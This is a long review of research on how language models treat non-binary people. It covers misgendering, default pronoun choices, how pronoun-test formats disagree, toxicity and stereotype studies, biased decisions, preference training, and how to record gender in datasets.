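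The models gendered people most often when the text used a title or a family word. This is partly reasonable, since "Mrs" is good evidence that someone is a woman. But GPT-4o called a Mrs Thompson *she* in its own sentences even though the original text consistently used *they*, which the model kept inside a quotation.

Both models also gendered the people who wrote the texts. One writer admitted to hunting on national park land, and GPT-4o turned this into a report about a hunter who "found himself" in a confrontation. The only hint of the writer's gender in the original was the hunting. Another wrote that Emma had broken up with them, and Gemini called Emma "his partner", apparently on the assumption that a woman's partner must be a man. The models weren't consistent. When someone wrote about marrying a woman called Joselyn, GPT-4o wrote of "their engagement".

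Some rewrites turned one person into several. "They are not the best journalist" became "these 'journalists'", and a neighbour, Mr Jackson, whom the text called *they*, became "the Jacksons". This mistake is easy to overlook in ordinary text, where most uses of *they* are plural. Hartmann estimates that Kimi K3, a newer model, would score 98.6% on a natural mix of examples, up from 94.5%, even though singular *they* was its weakest category.

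Because the test allows neutral pronouns, it can miss misgendering and stereotyping. *ProText* acknowledges that using *they* for someone who has said they use *he* or *she* can itself be misgendering, and that transgender people often experience it as a slight. It suggests changing the rule for any test in which people state such a preference. Nobody does in its own texts, but the models did replace *he* with *they* for a florist and a hairdresser, both jobs that people associate with women, and for a graphic designer. The models never did this when the pronoun matched the stereotype, so they were more likely to replace *he* when a man's job was associated with women. The test counted this as acceptable, so the figure of under 5% leaves out this kind of stereotyping.

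Summaries have similar problems. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, had GPT-4o summarise invented meeting transcripts in 27 languages and dialects. Native speakers found that 70% of the summaries gave someone a gender without evidence and 26% got a known gender wrong. Instructions written for each language reduced these figures to 24% and 14%. The rates would probably be lower in English alone, because many of the languages require gendered endings. The researchers also deliberately left one person's gender unclear in some transcripts.

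### Which pronoun models choose by default

Models rarely use *they* for a character in a story, although it would let them avoid guessing the character's gender. *Neutrality Bites* (Finkley, Li and Walsh, 2026) asked six models to continue a story that begins "... and then the bear said, 'I must go to the river.'" The study varied the prompt across seven animals and four places and collected 23,800 stories. For comparison, it had answers from about 1,300 people, all given the river version. The table shows the percentage of stories that used each kind of pronoun for the animal.

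| Who wrote the stories | Neutral or no pronoun | Masculine | Feminine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 33.0 | 65.2 | 1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.6 | 62.7 | 1.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.0 | 34.3 | 3.8 |
| All six models | 57.2 | 40.6 | 2.2 |
| All six models, river only | 65.6 | 31.6 | 2.8 |
| People, river only | 46.7 | 39.8 | 13.4 |

The neutral stories nearly always used *it* or repeated the animal's name, and only two used *they* for a single character. Finkley and colleagues argue that this neutrality hides a bias, because when the models gendered a character, they made it masculine 95% of the time.

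Their comparison with people is mismatched because it uses the models' average across all four places but people's answers about the river alone. This makes the models look slightly more inclined than people to choose *he*. On the river stories alone, the models chose it less often than people did. Female characters were still scarcer in the models' river stories, where they made up 8% of the gendered animals, compared with 25% in people's.

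These results may not apply to human characters, since *it* is an ordinary pronoun for an animal and an insulting one for most people. Stories about workers lean the other way, towards women. In *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), ten models wrote stories about people in 106 occupations. At least 80% of the characters were women in 35 of the occupations, and men in only five. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) compared model-written profiles of workers in 41 occupations with US employment figures. Women were modestly overrepresented on average, especially among engineers and software developers, while men were overrepresented among truck drivers, electricians and construction workers. The models' developers may have overcorrected an older bias towards men, but these counts can't establish the cause.

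In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), ChatGPT wrote 40 stories about "a person". It used *she* in 22, *he* in 15 and no pronoun in three, but never *they*. When the prompt asked for a non-binary character, it used *they* every time. ChatGPT seems to have used *they* as the pronoun for non-binary people rather than as a way to leave gender open. That usage doesn't work for non-binary people who use other pronouns, or for characters whose gender doesn't matter to the story.

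These defaults shift when a prompt resembles a test for gender bias, so such tests may overstate how often models use *they* elsewhere. When a model uses singular *they*, it usually leaves the person's gender open. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* found that only 1.5% of such texts went on to state it. The newest models in these studies date from late 2025, and later models may have different defaults.

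### Scoring the same item in two ways

Researchers often use gap-filling tests to predict what models will write, because filled gaps are much easier to score than free writing. Subramonian and colleagues checked whether this works by converting tests from each format into the other.

One of their examples starts with a sentence from TANGO: "Jaime is an American actor and they are known for their roles in film." A small Llama model continued, "In 2017, she played the role of the main character", which misgenders Jaime. To turn this into a gap-filling item, the researchers kept both sentences and removed *she*. They checked which of *he*, *she*, *they* or *xe* made the whole text most probable.

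A fill-in-the-gap test can also be turned into a free-writing test. One item reuses the Aamari example from the 2023 test by Hossain and colleagues, with the name changed to Reise and the pronoun still *xe*. In one version, the researchers cut the text off just before the gap and let the model continue freely. In another, they filled the gap correctly and checked whether the model kept using *xe* afterwards.

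They did this with six open-weight models and three tests: TANGO, the 2023 test and the part of RUFF without distractors. On 20.2% of items, the two methods disagreed about whether the model had misgendered the person. For items with *xe*, they disagreed on 24.2%. In an example from Subramonian and colleagues, a model chose *He* for the gap about Reise but wrote "Xe would never cry" when it continued the text freely.

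Agreement on about 80% of items can arise by chance when a model passes most of them. If a model passes 90% of items under each method and the two sets of results are unrelated, the methods will still agree on 82% of items (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). On items from the 2023 test, the correlation between the two results ranged from −0.05 to 0.18, depending on the model and pronoun. Passing a gap item therefore told us almost nothing about whether the model would pass the same item in free writing, partly because the models failed too few items to compare. The correlation was higher on TANGO, at 0.40 to 0.76, probably because the model had written the words around each gap itself.

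The methods can disagree even when nothing about the model changes. Leaving aside an adjustment for length, a gap-filling test gives each pronoun this score:

score = P(pronoun | text before the gap) × P(text after the gap | text before it and the pronoun)

In free writing, only the first of these probabilities affects the choice of pronoun, because the rest of the sentence doesn't exist yet. The test also always takes the pronoun with the highest score, whereas a model that is writing usually picks one at random according to the probabilities. Suppose a model gives *xe* a probability of 60% and *he* 40%, and the rest of the sentence fits both equally well. The model will pass the gap-filling item every time but misgender Reise in four out of ten continuations. If the probabilities are reversed, it will fail the item every time but still write *xe* in four out of ten continuations.

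### What human readers noticed

Two of the researchers also read 2,400 continuations. On a sample that both labelled, they agreed about the pronouns 96% of the time. The first-pronoun rule often matched their labels at a lower rate.

The rule misses mistakes that come after the first pronoun. In one text about Torre, whose pronouns were *he/him/his*, Llama 3.1 70B began correctly with *him*. It then repeated the passage, giving Torre's pronouns first as *they/them/theirs* and then as *she/her/hers*. The rule passed this text because the first pronoun was right.

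The rule can also flag correct pronouns as mistakes. A dietitian whose pronoun was *he* noted that people are better at writing things down than at remembering "them". The rule counted *them* as a wrong pronoun for the dietitian, although it referred to the things.

Models can also pass by avoiding pronouns. One continuation about someone called Casy repeated the name instead, as in "Casy likes to go camping." Subramonian and colleagues counted texts like this as correct because they don't misgender anyone, whereas Shan and colleagues marked them down. The difference matters especially for neopronouns. Llama 3.1 70B tended to avoid pronouns for people who used *xe*, although it used the other pronouns correctly. A model can therefore have a low rate of misgendering even if it rarely uses someone's pronoun.

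Words other than pronouns can also gender a person. After reading that Elizabeth's pronouns were *he/him/his*, one model wrote "Elizabeth is a girl." A program that checks only pronouns would miss this. Even a human reader can't always be sure it is misgendering, because some people who use *he* describe themselves as women. But nothing in the text supported the claim, so the model was at least guessing.

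Using a language model to do the scoring can also go wrong. Sitaram and colleagues compared GPT-4o's judgements of the meeting summaries with those of native speakers, on a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.42 on whether a summary assumed a gender and only 0.14 on whether it got one wrong. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, native speakers found slightly more mistakes after the researchers added their instructions, while GPT-4o found fewer, so anyone relying on GPT-4o alone would have concluded that the instructions helped in all four languages.

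### What a high template score means

A high score on a template test is good evidence that a model can use the pronoun given in a short passage and prefers it to the alternatives. That is progress since 2023. The score doesn't measure how often the model will misgender someone in its own writing, or whether it will avoid their pronoun or call them a "girl".

Longer texts also give a model more chances to make a mistake. GPT-4o filled about 97% of neopronoun gaps correctly in 2025. If it were equally accurate in free writing and its errors were independent, a text with 20 pronouns would have about a 52% chance of containing no mistakes (0.968²⁰ ≈ 0.52). The errors aren't really independent, since models in Subramonian and colleagues' study did better once the right pronoun had appeared again, but even a small error rate per pronoun can affect many long documents.

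Subramonian and colleagues recommend testing a model on the kind of task it will do. For a tool that summarises meetings, people would read summaries of meetings whose participants' pronouns they know. If they read 300 and found no mistakes, the true error rate for similar meetings would probably be below 1%.

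## Are language models biased against non-binary people beyond pronouns?

A model can get someone's pronouns right and still write insulting things about them, link their gender with illness, or reject their loan application. It can also leave non-binary people out altogether. Researchers have measured all of these, with mixed results. Older models wrote more hostile text about some non-binary identities and associated them with mental illness. But when researchers asked models to make decisions about people, several treated non-binary people better than men.

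Many studies also pool non-binary people with transgender people, or with LGBTQ people in general, which can hide differences between the groups.

### Hostile text

One half of TANGO tests misgendering, and the other tests what models write after a sentence discloses someone's gender. Ovalle and colleagues had small versions of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, each with about 350 million parameters, continue sentences such as "Cypress is genderfluid and". They then used Perspective, a Google tool that scores how rude or disrespectful a comment is, to rate each continuation from 0 to 1, and counted anything above 0.5 as toxic.

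| Gender in the sentence | Toxic continuations |
|---|---|
| Man | 0.5% |
| Gender neutral | 1% |
| Agender | 2% |
| Nonbinary | 3% |
| Transgender | 3% |
| Woman | 4% |
| Gender nonconforming | 9% |
| Genderqueer | 11% |
| Genderfluid | 16% |

Together, the transgender and non-binary labels led to toxic text 6% of the time, compared with 2% for *man* and *woman*. But *nonbinary* led to toxic text slightly less often than *woman*, while *genderfluid* led to it far more often than either. OPT produced the most toxic text, but it also tended to repeat itself, which may have raised its scores.

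The models also generated text mentioning genitals, as OPT did with Cypress. Of the continuations that did so, 98.9% were about people with a transgender or non-binary label. Seven of the nine labels in the table are transgender or non-binary, so the share would have been about 78% if every label had the same number of prompts and the models treated them all equally.

All these sentences are in the third person, so they test how a model writes about someone. That may differ from how a chatbot answers a user who has just come out to it.

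### Filters that react to identity words

Perspective may be responsible for part of TANGO's result. One continuation it rated as toxic only says, three times, that Merlyn, who is genderqueer, is a lesbian. The text is silly and presumptuous, but it isn't rude. A scoring tool that treats *lesbian* as a sign of abuse will find more toxicity in text about queer people, even when the text is polite. Ovalle and colleagues did check 20 of the texts flagged for *transgender* and agreed that 19 were toxic, which is some reassurance, but only for one of the nine labels.

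Filters can make this mistake because they learn from comments that people have labelled as abusive or harmless. If *queer* appears mostly in insults in those comments, the word alone will raise the score of any comment containing it. Reclaimed slurs, which began as insults but are now used by members of the insulted group for themselves, are even harder for filters to judge because the same sentence can be friendly from one writer and abusive from another.

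In *Do Language Models Know Their Slang?*, Denitto and Savoldi (2026) cite earlier findings that software is more likely to flag queer terms as hateful and often misreads reclaimed ones. *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) reports a similar bias in language models used to detect harmful speech. It is much less clear how often filters wrongly flag the speech of non-binary people in particular.

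Denitto and Savoldi had the same difficulty when they collected examples of queer slang from Urban Dictionary, a website of user-written definitions. They discarded 327 of 3,184 sentences as harmful or vulgar. Some may have been friendly uses of a reclaimed word, but the site doesn't reliably show who wrote an entry, so they left out the ambiguous ones to be safe. A filter that uses only the text of a comment has no better evidence, and if it takes the same approach, it deletes people's comments.

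### Mental illness and stereotypes

Text can be perfectly polite and still present being non-binary as a disorder. Hafner and colleagues, whose audit draws on Butler's theory of gender, looked for this in 16 pre-trained models from the GPT-2, RoBERTa, T5, Llama and Mistral families. They gave each model the opening "The person who is nonbinary has" and recorded the probability of 110 illnesses as the next words. They compared these with the probabilities after "The person who is a man has":

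score = log P(illness | nonbinary) − log P(illness | a man)

If *depression* had a probability of 0.002 after the first opening and 0.001 after the second, its score would be log 2, or about 0.69. A positive score means the model links the illness more strongly with a non-binary person than with a man.

In the largest model of each family, mental illnesses tended to score higher than physical ones after *nonbinary*. The results for *transgender*, *genderqueer*, *genderfluid* and *two-spirit* (a term some Indigenous North Americans use) were broadly similar. For *a woman*, only the GPT-2 and RoBERTa models showed this pattern. Body dysmorphia, a distressing preoccupation with a perceived flaw in one's appearance, was often among the illnesses that rose most. Others included post-traumatic stress disorder, panic disorder and anorexia.

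Some of this may reflect real differences in health. The TANGO paper cites research linking discrimination against transgender and non-binary people to higher rates of depression and anxiety. Hafner and colleagues didn't compare the models with medical statistics, so their result doesn't show whether the models exaggerate these differences. But even an accurate association can cause errors in software that doctors use. For example, the software may attribute a non-binary patient's physical symptom to anxiety because it associates being non-binary with mental illness.

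Another test for prejudice is whether a model assigns a stereotype a higher probability when it is about a queer person. *Evaluating and Mitigating Anti-LGBTQ Biases in German and Multilingual Language Models* (Morch and Braun, 2026) did this with pairs of German sentences, such as "Being genderfluid is caused by the media" and the same claim about being cisgender. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model assigns the higher probability to the sentence about the queer person, so 50% means no overall preference.

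Morch and Braun translated 45,540 sentence pairs into German from WinoQueer, an English test built from a survey of LGBTQ people. They wrote another 387 pairs based on the experiences of 103 German-speaking queer people. They tested eight fairly small models, including BERT and GPT-2, on both sets.

| | Translated pairs | Pairs from German speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary people, average of eight models | 68.7% | 35.7% |
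| Non-binary people, lowest and highest model | 51.4% to 89.2% | 10.4% to 84.4% |
| All groups, average of eight models | 49.3% | 56.3% |

Morch and Braun's figures for non-binary people don't support their conclusion that bias against non-binary and transgender people is consistently the strongest. The score for non-binary people was the highest of any group on the translated pairs but the lowest on the pairs from German speakers, where most models preferred the stereotype about the other person. The German BERT model did score 84.4% on the pairs from German speakers, so the bias may be real in some models, but this isn't enough evidence for a general claim.

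The comparison sentences are also odd. As Morch and Braun acknowledge, people mostly write *cisgender* and *heterosexual* when discussing queer topics. Hardly anyone claims that the media cause people to be cisgender, so a model might assign that sentence a low probability just because *cisgender* rarely appears in that context.

### Stereotypes about transgender people

Chatbots seldom express open prejudice, so researchers have borrowed indirect tests from psychology. Hirsch, Elichiry and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations*, asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok 3, to match positive and negative words with either *transgender* or *cisgender*. The main results have no separate figures for non-binary people. The score adds two shares and subtracts 1:

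bias = (share of *transgender* matches that are negative) + (share of *cisgender* matches that are positive) − 1

Suppose a model gets five positive and five negative words. If it matches *transgender* with four negative words and one positive, and *cisgender* with the other five, the score is 0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6, while an even split gives zero.

Most scores were above zero in both English and Spanish, most consistently for words about appearance, risk and truthfulness. Yet the models showed no bias when the researchers asked them about the subject directly. This suggests the models have learned to avoid stating the prejudice but have kept the association behind it. However, the test forces a choice, and a model that pairs *risk* with *transgender* may have learned this from articles about the risks transgender people face.

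QueerAF, a British outlet that campaigns for better media coverage of LGBTQ people, reports in *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini treat transgender people as a legal or medical issue in 94% of responses. QueerAF and a researcher drew on a survey of its readers to put 168 questions to each chatbot. The 94% includes every response that contained at least one legal or medical term.

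That is a very low threshold. Some of the questions were about healthcare and policy, which are hard to answer without such terms. "Why are some people transgender?" also naturally leads to an answer about biology and psychology. A long, sympathetic answer that mentions the National Health Service once would count the same as one that describes being transgender as an illness. Without the same count for questions about other groups, 94% isn't evidence of bias. The examples do show that the chatbots answered the question about causes with science and not with transgender people's own accounts, which is reasonable to criticise.

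### Decisions about people

The results for decisions are quite different. In *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions*, Tamkin, Askell and colleagues (2023) tested Claude 2.0, made by their employer, Anthropic. They wrote prompts for 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a mortgage or grant parole, in which *yes* was always the better outcome for the person. The prompts varied the person's age, race and gender, with *non-binary* as one of three genders.

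Claude 2.0 was more likely to answer yes for non-binary people than for men. The difference was larger when the prompt stated the person's gender than when the model had to infer it from a name. Telling the model that discrimination is illegal removed much of the difference. Claude 2.0 is several generations old, so this result is mainly evidence that bias in favour of non-binary people isn't new.

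In the hiring experiment in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, seven models assessed 120 real résumés, including versions with *they/them* after the name. The models generally rated candidates with *they/them* as the most qualified, but were not consistently more or less likely to hire them than men. Mistral and the smallest Llama 2 offered these candidates lower pay than men, while GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a larger Llama 2 offered them higher pay. The researchers suspect that some models may not have understood what *they/them* meant on a résumé. Although the paper is dated 2026, the models it tested are old.

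The strongest evidence of favourable treatment comes from Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*. They took 550 sentences about justice, such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard", and wrote 27 versions of each sentence, each with a different subject. Nine models then classified every version as fair or unfair. Existing labels, which the researchers treated as correct, marked half the sentences as fair.

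Their measure is the difference between two rates:

difference from group 1 to group 2 = (share of group 2's sentences judged fair) − (share of group 1's sentences judged fair)

If a model judges 50% of the men's sentences and 60% of the non-binary people's sentences to be fair, the difference from men to non-binary people is +0.10. A positive number therefore favours group 2, here non-binary people. The paper's explanation of the sign says the opposite, but its formula and conclusions are consistent.

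The table gives the non-binary rate minus the other group's rate, in percentage points, for the models at the two ends of the range and one in between.

| Model | Compared with men | Compared with women |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +29.5 | +19.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +9.8 | +5.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 1.5B | +0.6 (not significant) | −1.8 (not significant) |

The gap between non-binary people and men was statistically significant in seven of these eight models. Fernandes and colleagues discuss the ninth model, Grok 4 Fast Reasoning, separately and report the same pattern. They list the same two gaps for it as for Llama 3.1 8B, 29.5 and 19.0 points, so one of those pairs may be a copying error.

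The wording probably exaggerates the effect. In the third person, the men's version uses *he*, while the non-binary version begins "They, a non-binary person". Mentioning any identity might change a model's output. The versions with *I* and *you* make a fairer comparison because they can include "as a man", "as a woman" or "as a non-binary person".

Favourable treatment also made the models less accurate. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy was 8 percentage points lower on sentences about non-binary people than on sentences about men, probably because it accepted more bad arguments, such as "I deserve a pet from my parents because I am not responsible."

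Fernandes and colleagues suggest that the training data is the cause. Text about non-binary people often discusses equality and inclusion with sympathy, so a model may come to associate *non-binary* with fairness. This is plausible, but they didn't test it. Chatbot training could have the same effect if it rewards a model for being careful about minorities. Comparing each model before and after that training would help separate the two explanations.

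The word *fair* may also matter. Fernandes and colleagues changed the original labels, which were "reasonable" and "unreasonable". If the models associate *non-binary* with *fair*, the gap should shrink when the prompt asks whether a sentence is reasonable, which would be easy to test.

The conjecture is compatible with Hafner and colleagues' results. A sympathetic article about discrimination may well mention both fairness and depression, and a model could learn both associations from it.

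### Medical decisions about transgender and LGBTQ patients

The medical studies mostly cover transgender patients or LGBTQ patients as a group. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* notes that most research on bias in clinical tasks has dealt with race and binary gender.

Hirsch and colleagues also had the seven models act as appointment schedulers. Each time, a model had to give one appointment to either a cisgender or a transgender patient. The four OpenAI and Gemini models gave transgender patients significantly more of the appointments for HIV tests, other sexual health tests and mental health care. Most models gave cisgender patients more of the appointments for gynaecology and breast care.

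For gynaecology, the comparison is meaningful only if both patients have the relevant organs, as with a cisgender woman and a transgender man. Some models treated the woman as the obvious patient. That doesn't justify making the man wait longer, even if it might be a fair guess about who usually needs a gynaecologist. Giving both patients equally urgent symptoms reduced the differences but didn't remove them. Asking the models for an explanation often helped in gynaecology and prostate care, but not in mental health.

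*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* found a similar pattern in 136,000 responses from ten models about patients with digestive problems. The odds that a model would recommend a mental health assessment were 1.50 times as high for Black transgender women as for the control group, and 1.44 times as high for Black transgender men. If a model recommended an assessment for 20% of the control group, it would recommend one for about 27% of Black transgender women. Homeless, poor and unemployed patients had similar or higher odds, so the models may have been responding to signs of hardship in general.

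*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* reports a much larger ratio in its summary of a study of emergency cases by Omar and colleagues. The nine models in the study recommended mental health assessments six to seven times as often for LGBTQ patients as for other groups. The ratio is hard to interpret without the underlying rates, since going from 1% to 6% is very different from going from 10% to 60%.

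A mental health assessment may help a patient who needs one, so these recommendations aren't obviously bad. But an assessment is worse for a person with stomach pain if it replaces a test or suggests that the pain is imaginary.

### Absence

Tests for hostile text can miss the omission of non-binary people, because a model that never mentions them won't insult them. But it is hard to say how often a model should mention them, since they are a small minority and even an unbiased model would rarely write about them unless asked.

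Hafner and colleagues gave models openings such as "The person who has testosterone is" and compared the probabilities of gender words with those of 47 random nouns, including *windscreen* and *courthouse*. All the models they tested gave *a man* or *a woman* the highest probability of the gender words, which is reasonable because most people are one or the other. But T5-3B gave all the other gender words, including *nonbinary* and *transgender*, a lower probability than a typical random noun. Mixtral did the same for *genderqueer*, *genderfluid* and *two-spirit*. The small number of people with these identities can't explain this, because nouns such as *windscreen* don't describe people at all.

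The number of tokens in a word could explain some of the apparent bias, because words that split into more tokens tend to get lower probabilities. Hafner and colleagues chose nouns of 9 to 13 letters, but even words with the same number of letters can split into different numbers of tokens.

In the same study, larger models linked men and women more strongly with the expected sex characteristics than smaller models did, so larger models don't necessarily represent gender more broadly. A model that learns more about how people usually write also learns more of their usual assumptions.

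Non-binary people are also largely missing from the bias tests that developers use. Ovalle, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2024), in *The Root Shapes the Fruit*, reviewed the public documentation of 15 leading model families. Every public test of social bias that the developers used covered men and women, but few covered anyone else. One exception, the set of decisions that Tamkin and colleagues wrote for Claude, includes *non-binary* but no other identity besides male and female. The documentation for three of the families described no bias testing.

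### Does preference training remove the bias?

Developers turn a raw language model into an assistant in stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers to make the one people preferred more likely than the one they rejected. This second stage is meant to make the model more helpful and less harmful, so one might expect it to reduce hostility towards minorities.

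Ovalle and colleagues tested this in *The Root Shapes the Fruit* by comparing four open models, first released in 2023, at different stages of training. They reused the disclosure sentences from TANGO, but had another program judge whether each continuation portrayed the person positively, negatively or neutrally. The table shows the percentage of continuations that portrayed transgender and non-binary people negatively, minus the percentage for men and women. There are no separate figures for non-binary people.

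| Model | Raw model | Example answers only | Preference training only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 14.7 | 14.6 | 10.9 | 14.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 11.3 | 12.5 | 8.0 | 15.5 |
| Llama 7B | 7.0 | 10.2 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Llama 13B | 3.9 | 12.3 | 9.5 | 13.1 |

Preference training alone clearly narrowed the gap in the two Pythia models. It made almost no difference to Llama 7B, although the paper counts this as a third significant improvement. It more than doubled the gap in Llama 13B. After both stages, which is the usual procedure, the gap was wider than in the raw model for three of the four models and the same for the fourth.

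Ovalle and colleagues suspect that the training examples are a cause of the bias. One of the datasets includes insults and sexual content so that the assistant can demonstrate a refusal. Preference training pairs a good answer with a bad one, but supervised fine-tuning uses only the preferred answer, so the model may learn the hostile language without learning what was wrong with it. They didn't test this by removing those examples.

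Negative portrayals aren't always hostile. In one pair of texts, the base Llama 13B wrote that a bigender person called Gentle was going through a slow but important transition. After preference training, it wrote that Gentle was afraid of being fired if the bosses found out. The second text is sadder, but it could equally be read as a criticism of the bosses. Still, a model that always tells sad stories about non-binary people has a bias worth correcting.

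In the original TANGO study, most phrasings such as "came out as genderfluid" led to less toxic text than "is genderfluid". In the later study, they led to more negative portrayals. The results may differ because text can be negative without being toxic, as in a story about coming out and losing one's friends.

The researchers also measured what preference training itself rewards. They took pairs of insulting sentences from WinoQueer, one about a transgender or non-binary group and one about a binary gender group, and calculated for each:

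reward = log (probability after preference training ÷ probability before it)

If a model had no bias, the sentence about the transgender or non-binary group would have the higher reward in about half the pairs. It did in 51% to 92% of pairs, depending on the model. Preference training may have strengthened the prejudice, or it may have made words like *transgender* more probable in all sentences, including kind ones. Running the same calculation on neutral sentences would show which explanation is right.

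These results don't show that preference training usually makes bias worse. The four models are small and old, and companies now use much more data and other methods. Some later chatbots favoured non-binary people in the moral-judgment study, but people outside the companies can't easily tell which stage of training caused that. Ovalle and colleagues recommend that developers publish their starting models and preference data so that others can check.

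## How can data and models be changed to handle more than two genders?

Developers can change the data they collect about people or the models they train on text. Changing the data can be as simple as deleting a question from a form.

### When to record gender

Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, gives researchers and companies four guidelines:

- Say what "gender" means in the study.
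- Use gender only if the question requires it.
- Explain how each person or text got its gender label.
- When asking people their gender, allow for the difficulty some will have in answering.

Larson gives an example of why the labelling matters. One team found male and female Twitter users partly through accounts linked to fraternities, sororities and hygiene products, then trained a program to predict gender from tweets. The program may have done well simply by recognising the kind of clue the team had used to pick the users. Readers can see this problem only because the team described its method.

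Larson calls people's own answers about their gender the "gold standard" for most purposes. An exception is a study of whether a teacher treats boys and girls differently, which requires data on what gender the teacher thinks each pupil is.

A reviewer objected that the second guideline could discourage developers from checking their systems for bias. Larson replied that developers need gender data for such a check. This is a fair answer, but they have to plan the check before collecting data, because they can't later measure a gap between groups that their data doesn't distinguish.

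### Four ways to record it

| Method | Sample size | Privacy | Comparability |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gender field | No groups to compare | Nothing to leak | None with data that records gender |
| Self-description in a text box | Answers scatter across many labels | A rare label can identify someone | Depends on how the analyst groups the labels |
| Two questions, on sex recorded at birth and current gender | Splits small groups further | Can reveal that someone is transgender | Good with surveys that ask the same questions |
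| Pronouns | Few people in each of the rarer groups | Can reveal that someone is non-binary or transgender | Poor with gender statistics |

Removing the gender field has fewer drawbacks than it seems to if the software only handles text. A company can test whether its chatbot uses *xe* correctly by writing its own test sentences, without knowing any customer's gender. But without the field, it can't find out whether non-binary customers get worse service.

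A text box avoids the label "other", which Larson warns some people may find degrading. It also avoids a long list of genders, which could alert participants that the study is about gender and change how they behave. But someone has to group the answers. In an earlier study, Larson received eight different labels, including "Fem", "female", "Cis Male" and "M", and sorted them into two groups called Gender F and Gender M. Larson acknowledges that the result was still binary, but readers could see how the labels had been grouped.

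Canada's 2021 census used the two-question method, which asks for sex at birth and current gender. Comparing the answers identifies transgender men and women, whom a question about current gender alone would not distinguish from other men and women. This makes the method useful for studying transgender people's health or pay, but it also makes a data leak more dangerous for them. A program that only writes emails does not need anyone's sex at birth.

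Pronouns suit that program better. The field should accept more than one set, and nobody should later treat it as a record of gender.

### What 40 people can show

Suppose a company surveys 4,000 customers, 40 of whom are non-binary, and asks whether its voice assistant usually understands them. Half of the 40 say yes. If a share p of n randomly chosen people give an answer, an approximate 95% confidence interval for the true share is

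p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5 and n = 40, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.25 / 40) ≈ 0.155, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 65%. If 60% of the other customers say yes, the company can't tell whether the assistant works less well for non-binary people or the gap is due to chance. If 85% say yes, the gap is clear even with 40 people.

Halving the margin takes four times as many people, so the company would need 160 non-binary respondents. At the same rate of 1%, that means surveying 16,000 customers. Splitting the 40 by sex recorded at birth into two groups of 20 would instead widen the margin to about 22 points for each group. Recruiting extra non-binary people through LGBTQ organisations would be cheaper, but those recruits may differ from the company's other non-binary customers.

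### Labelling people and protecting them

The members of a small group are also easier to identify. *Gender Gap in Natural Language Processing Research* (2020) warns that some genders may have so few researchers in the field that even totals could reveal who they are.

The problem is worse with speech, because a voice is harder to anonymise than a text. *Queer inclusion in speech datasets* (Sheppard, Ovalle and colleagues, 2026) audited six English datasets that researchers use, or are likely to use, to test whether speech software works equally well for different groups. It counted people as queer if their gender labels showed that they were transgender or non-binary.

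| Dataset | Speakers | Gender options | Queer speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice 22.0 | 94,911 | Four | 0% |
| Casual Conversations V2 | about 5,567 | Five | 1.44% |
| Fairspeech | 593 | Two | 0% |
| EdAcc | 122 | Free text | 0.82% |
| English Dialects | 120 | Two | 0% |
| L2-ARCTIC | 24 | Two | 0% |

EdAcc's 0.82% is one person. The zero for Common Voice, which anyone with a microphone can join, means that nobody chose "transgender" or "non-binary". Some of its almost 95,000 speakers are surely one or the other, but they may not have wanted to attach that label to a public recording of their voice, or the options may not have suited them. Contributors can pick only one option, so a transgender woman has to choose between "transgender" and "female/feminine".

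Some dataset creators also remove non-binary people. Sheppard and colleagues quote a paper that left out non-binary speakers because it had too few recordings of them and might "show skewed results". They attribute the quotation to Fairspeech, but cite a paper about a different dataset.

Measuring how well speech software works for non-binary people requires labelled recordings, but the same labels could help someone build a program that guesses a stranger's gender or sexuality from their voice. Two datasets made with queer speakers handle this risk differently. Anyone who wants the recordings in the Mid-Atlantic Gender Expansive Speech Corpus, which has 14 speakers, must first meet the lead researcher. A Palette of Transmasculine Voices, with 20 speakers, is free to download but meant only for clinical uses such as voice coaching.

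The meeting is probably the stronger protection, since terms of use don't stop people who ignore them. But 14 speakers are too few for precise results. If a system understood half of them, the margin of error would be about 26 percentage points. Alternatively, the owner of a larger dataset could keep the recordings private, test other developers' systems on them and publish only the error rates, though speakers would still have to trust the owner.

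### Making room for new pronouns

Models have a different problem, because people keep coining pronouns after training ends. Lauscher, Crowley and Hovy (2022), in *Welcome to the Modern World of Pronouns*, searched 127 million lines of Reddit text for words ending in *-self* or *-selves*. They found *themself* 24,697 times and *xemself* 24 times. Many forms built from nouns, such as *peachself*, appeared once.

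They argue that software should not guess anyone's pronouns, and that it should accept both known neopronouns and ones it has never seen. It should also let people use several sets, change them, and tell the system which to use. They compare four designs:

- **Ordinary training.** The model learns each pronoun from text, like any other word. This meets none of the requirements.
- **Buckets.** The system sorts pronouns into masculine, feminine and other. New ones have somewhere to go, but the system still makes assumptions about identity and is likely to serve "other" worse.
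- **One placeholder.** The system replaces every pronoun with the same symbol, so it can't treat *xe* differently from *she*. This meets every requirement except letting people set their pronouns.
- **Adding pronouns later.** The system starts with a generic pronoun such as *they* and switches when it learns which ones a person uses. This can meet all the requirements.

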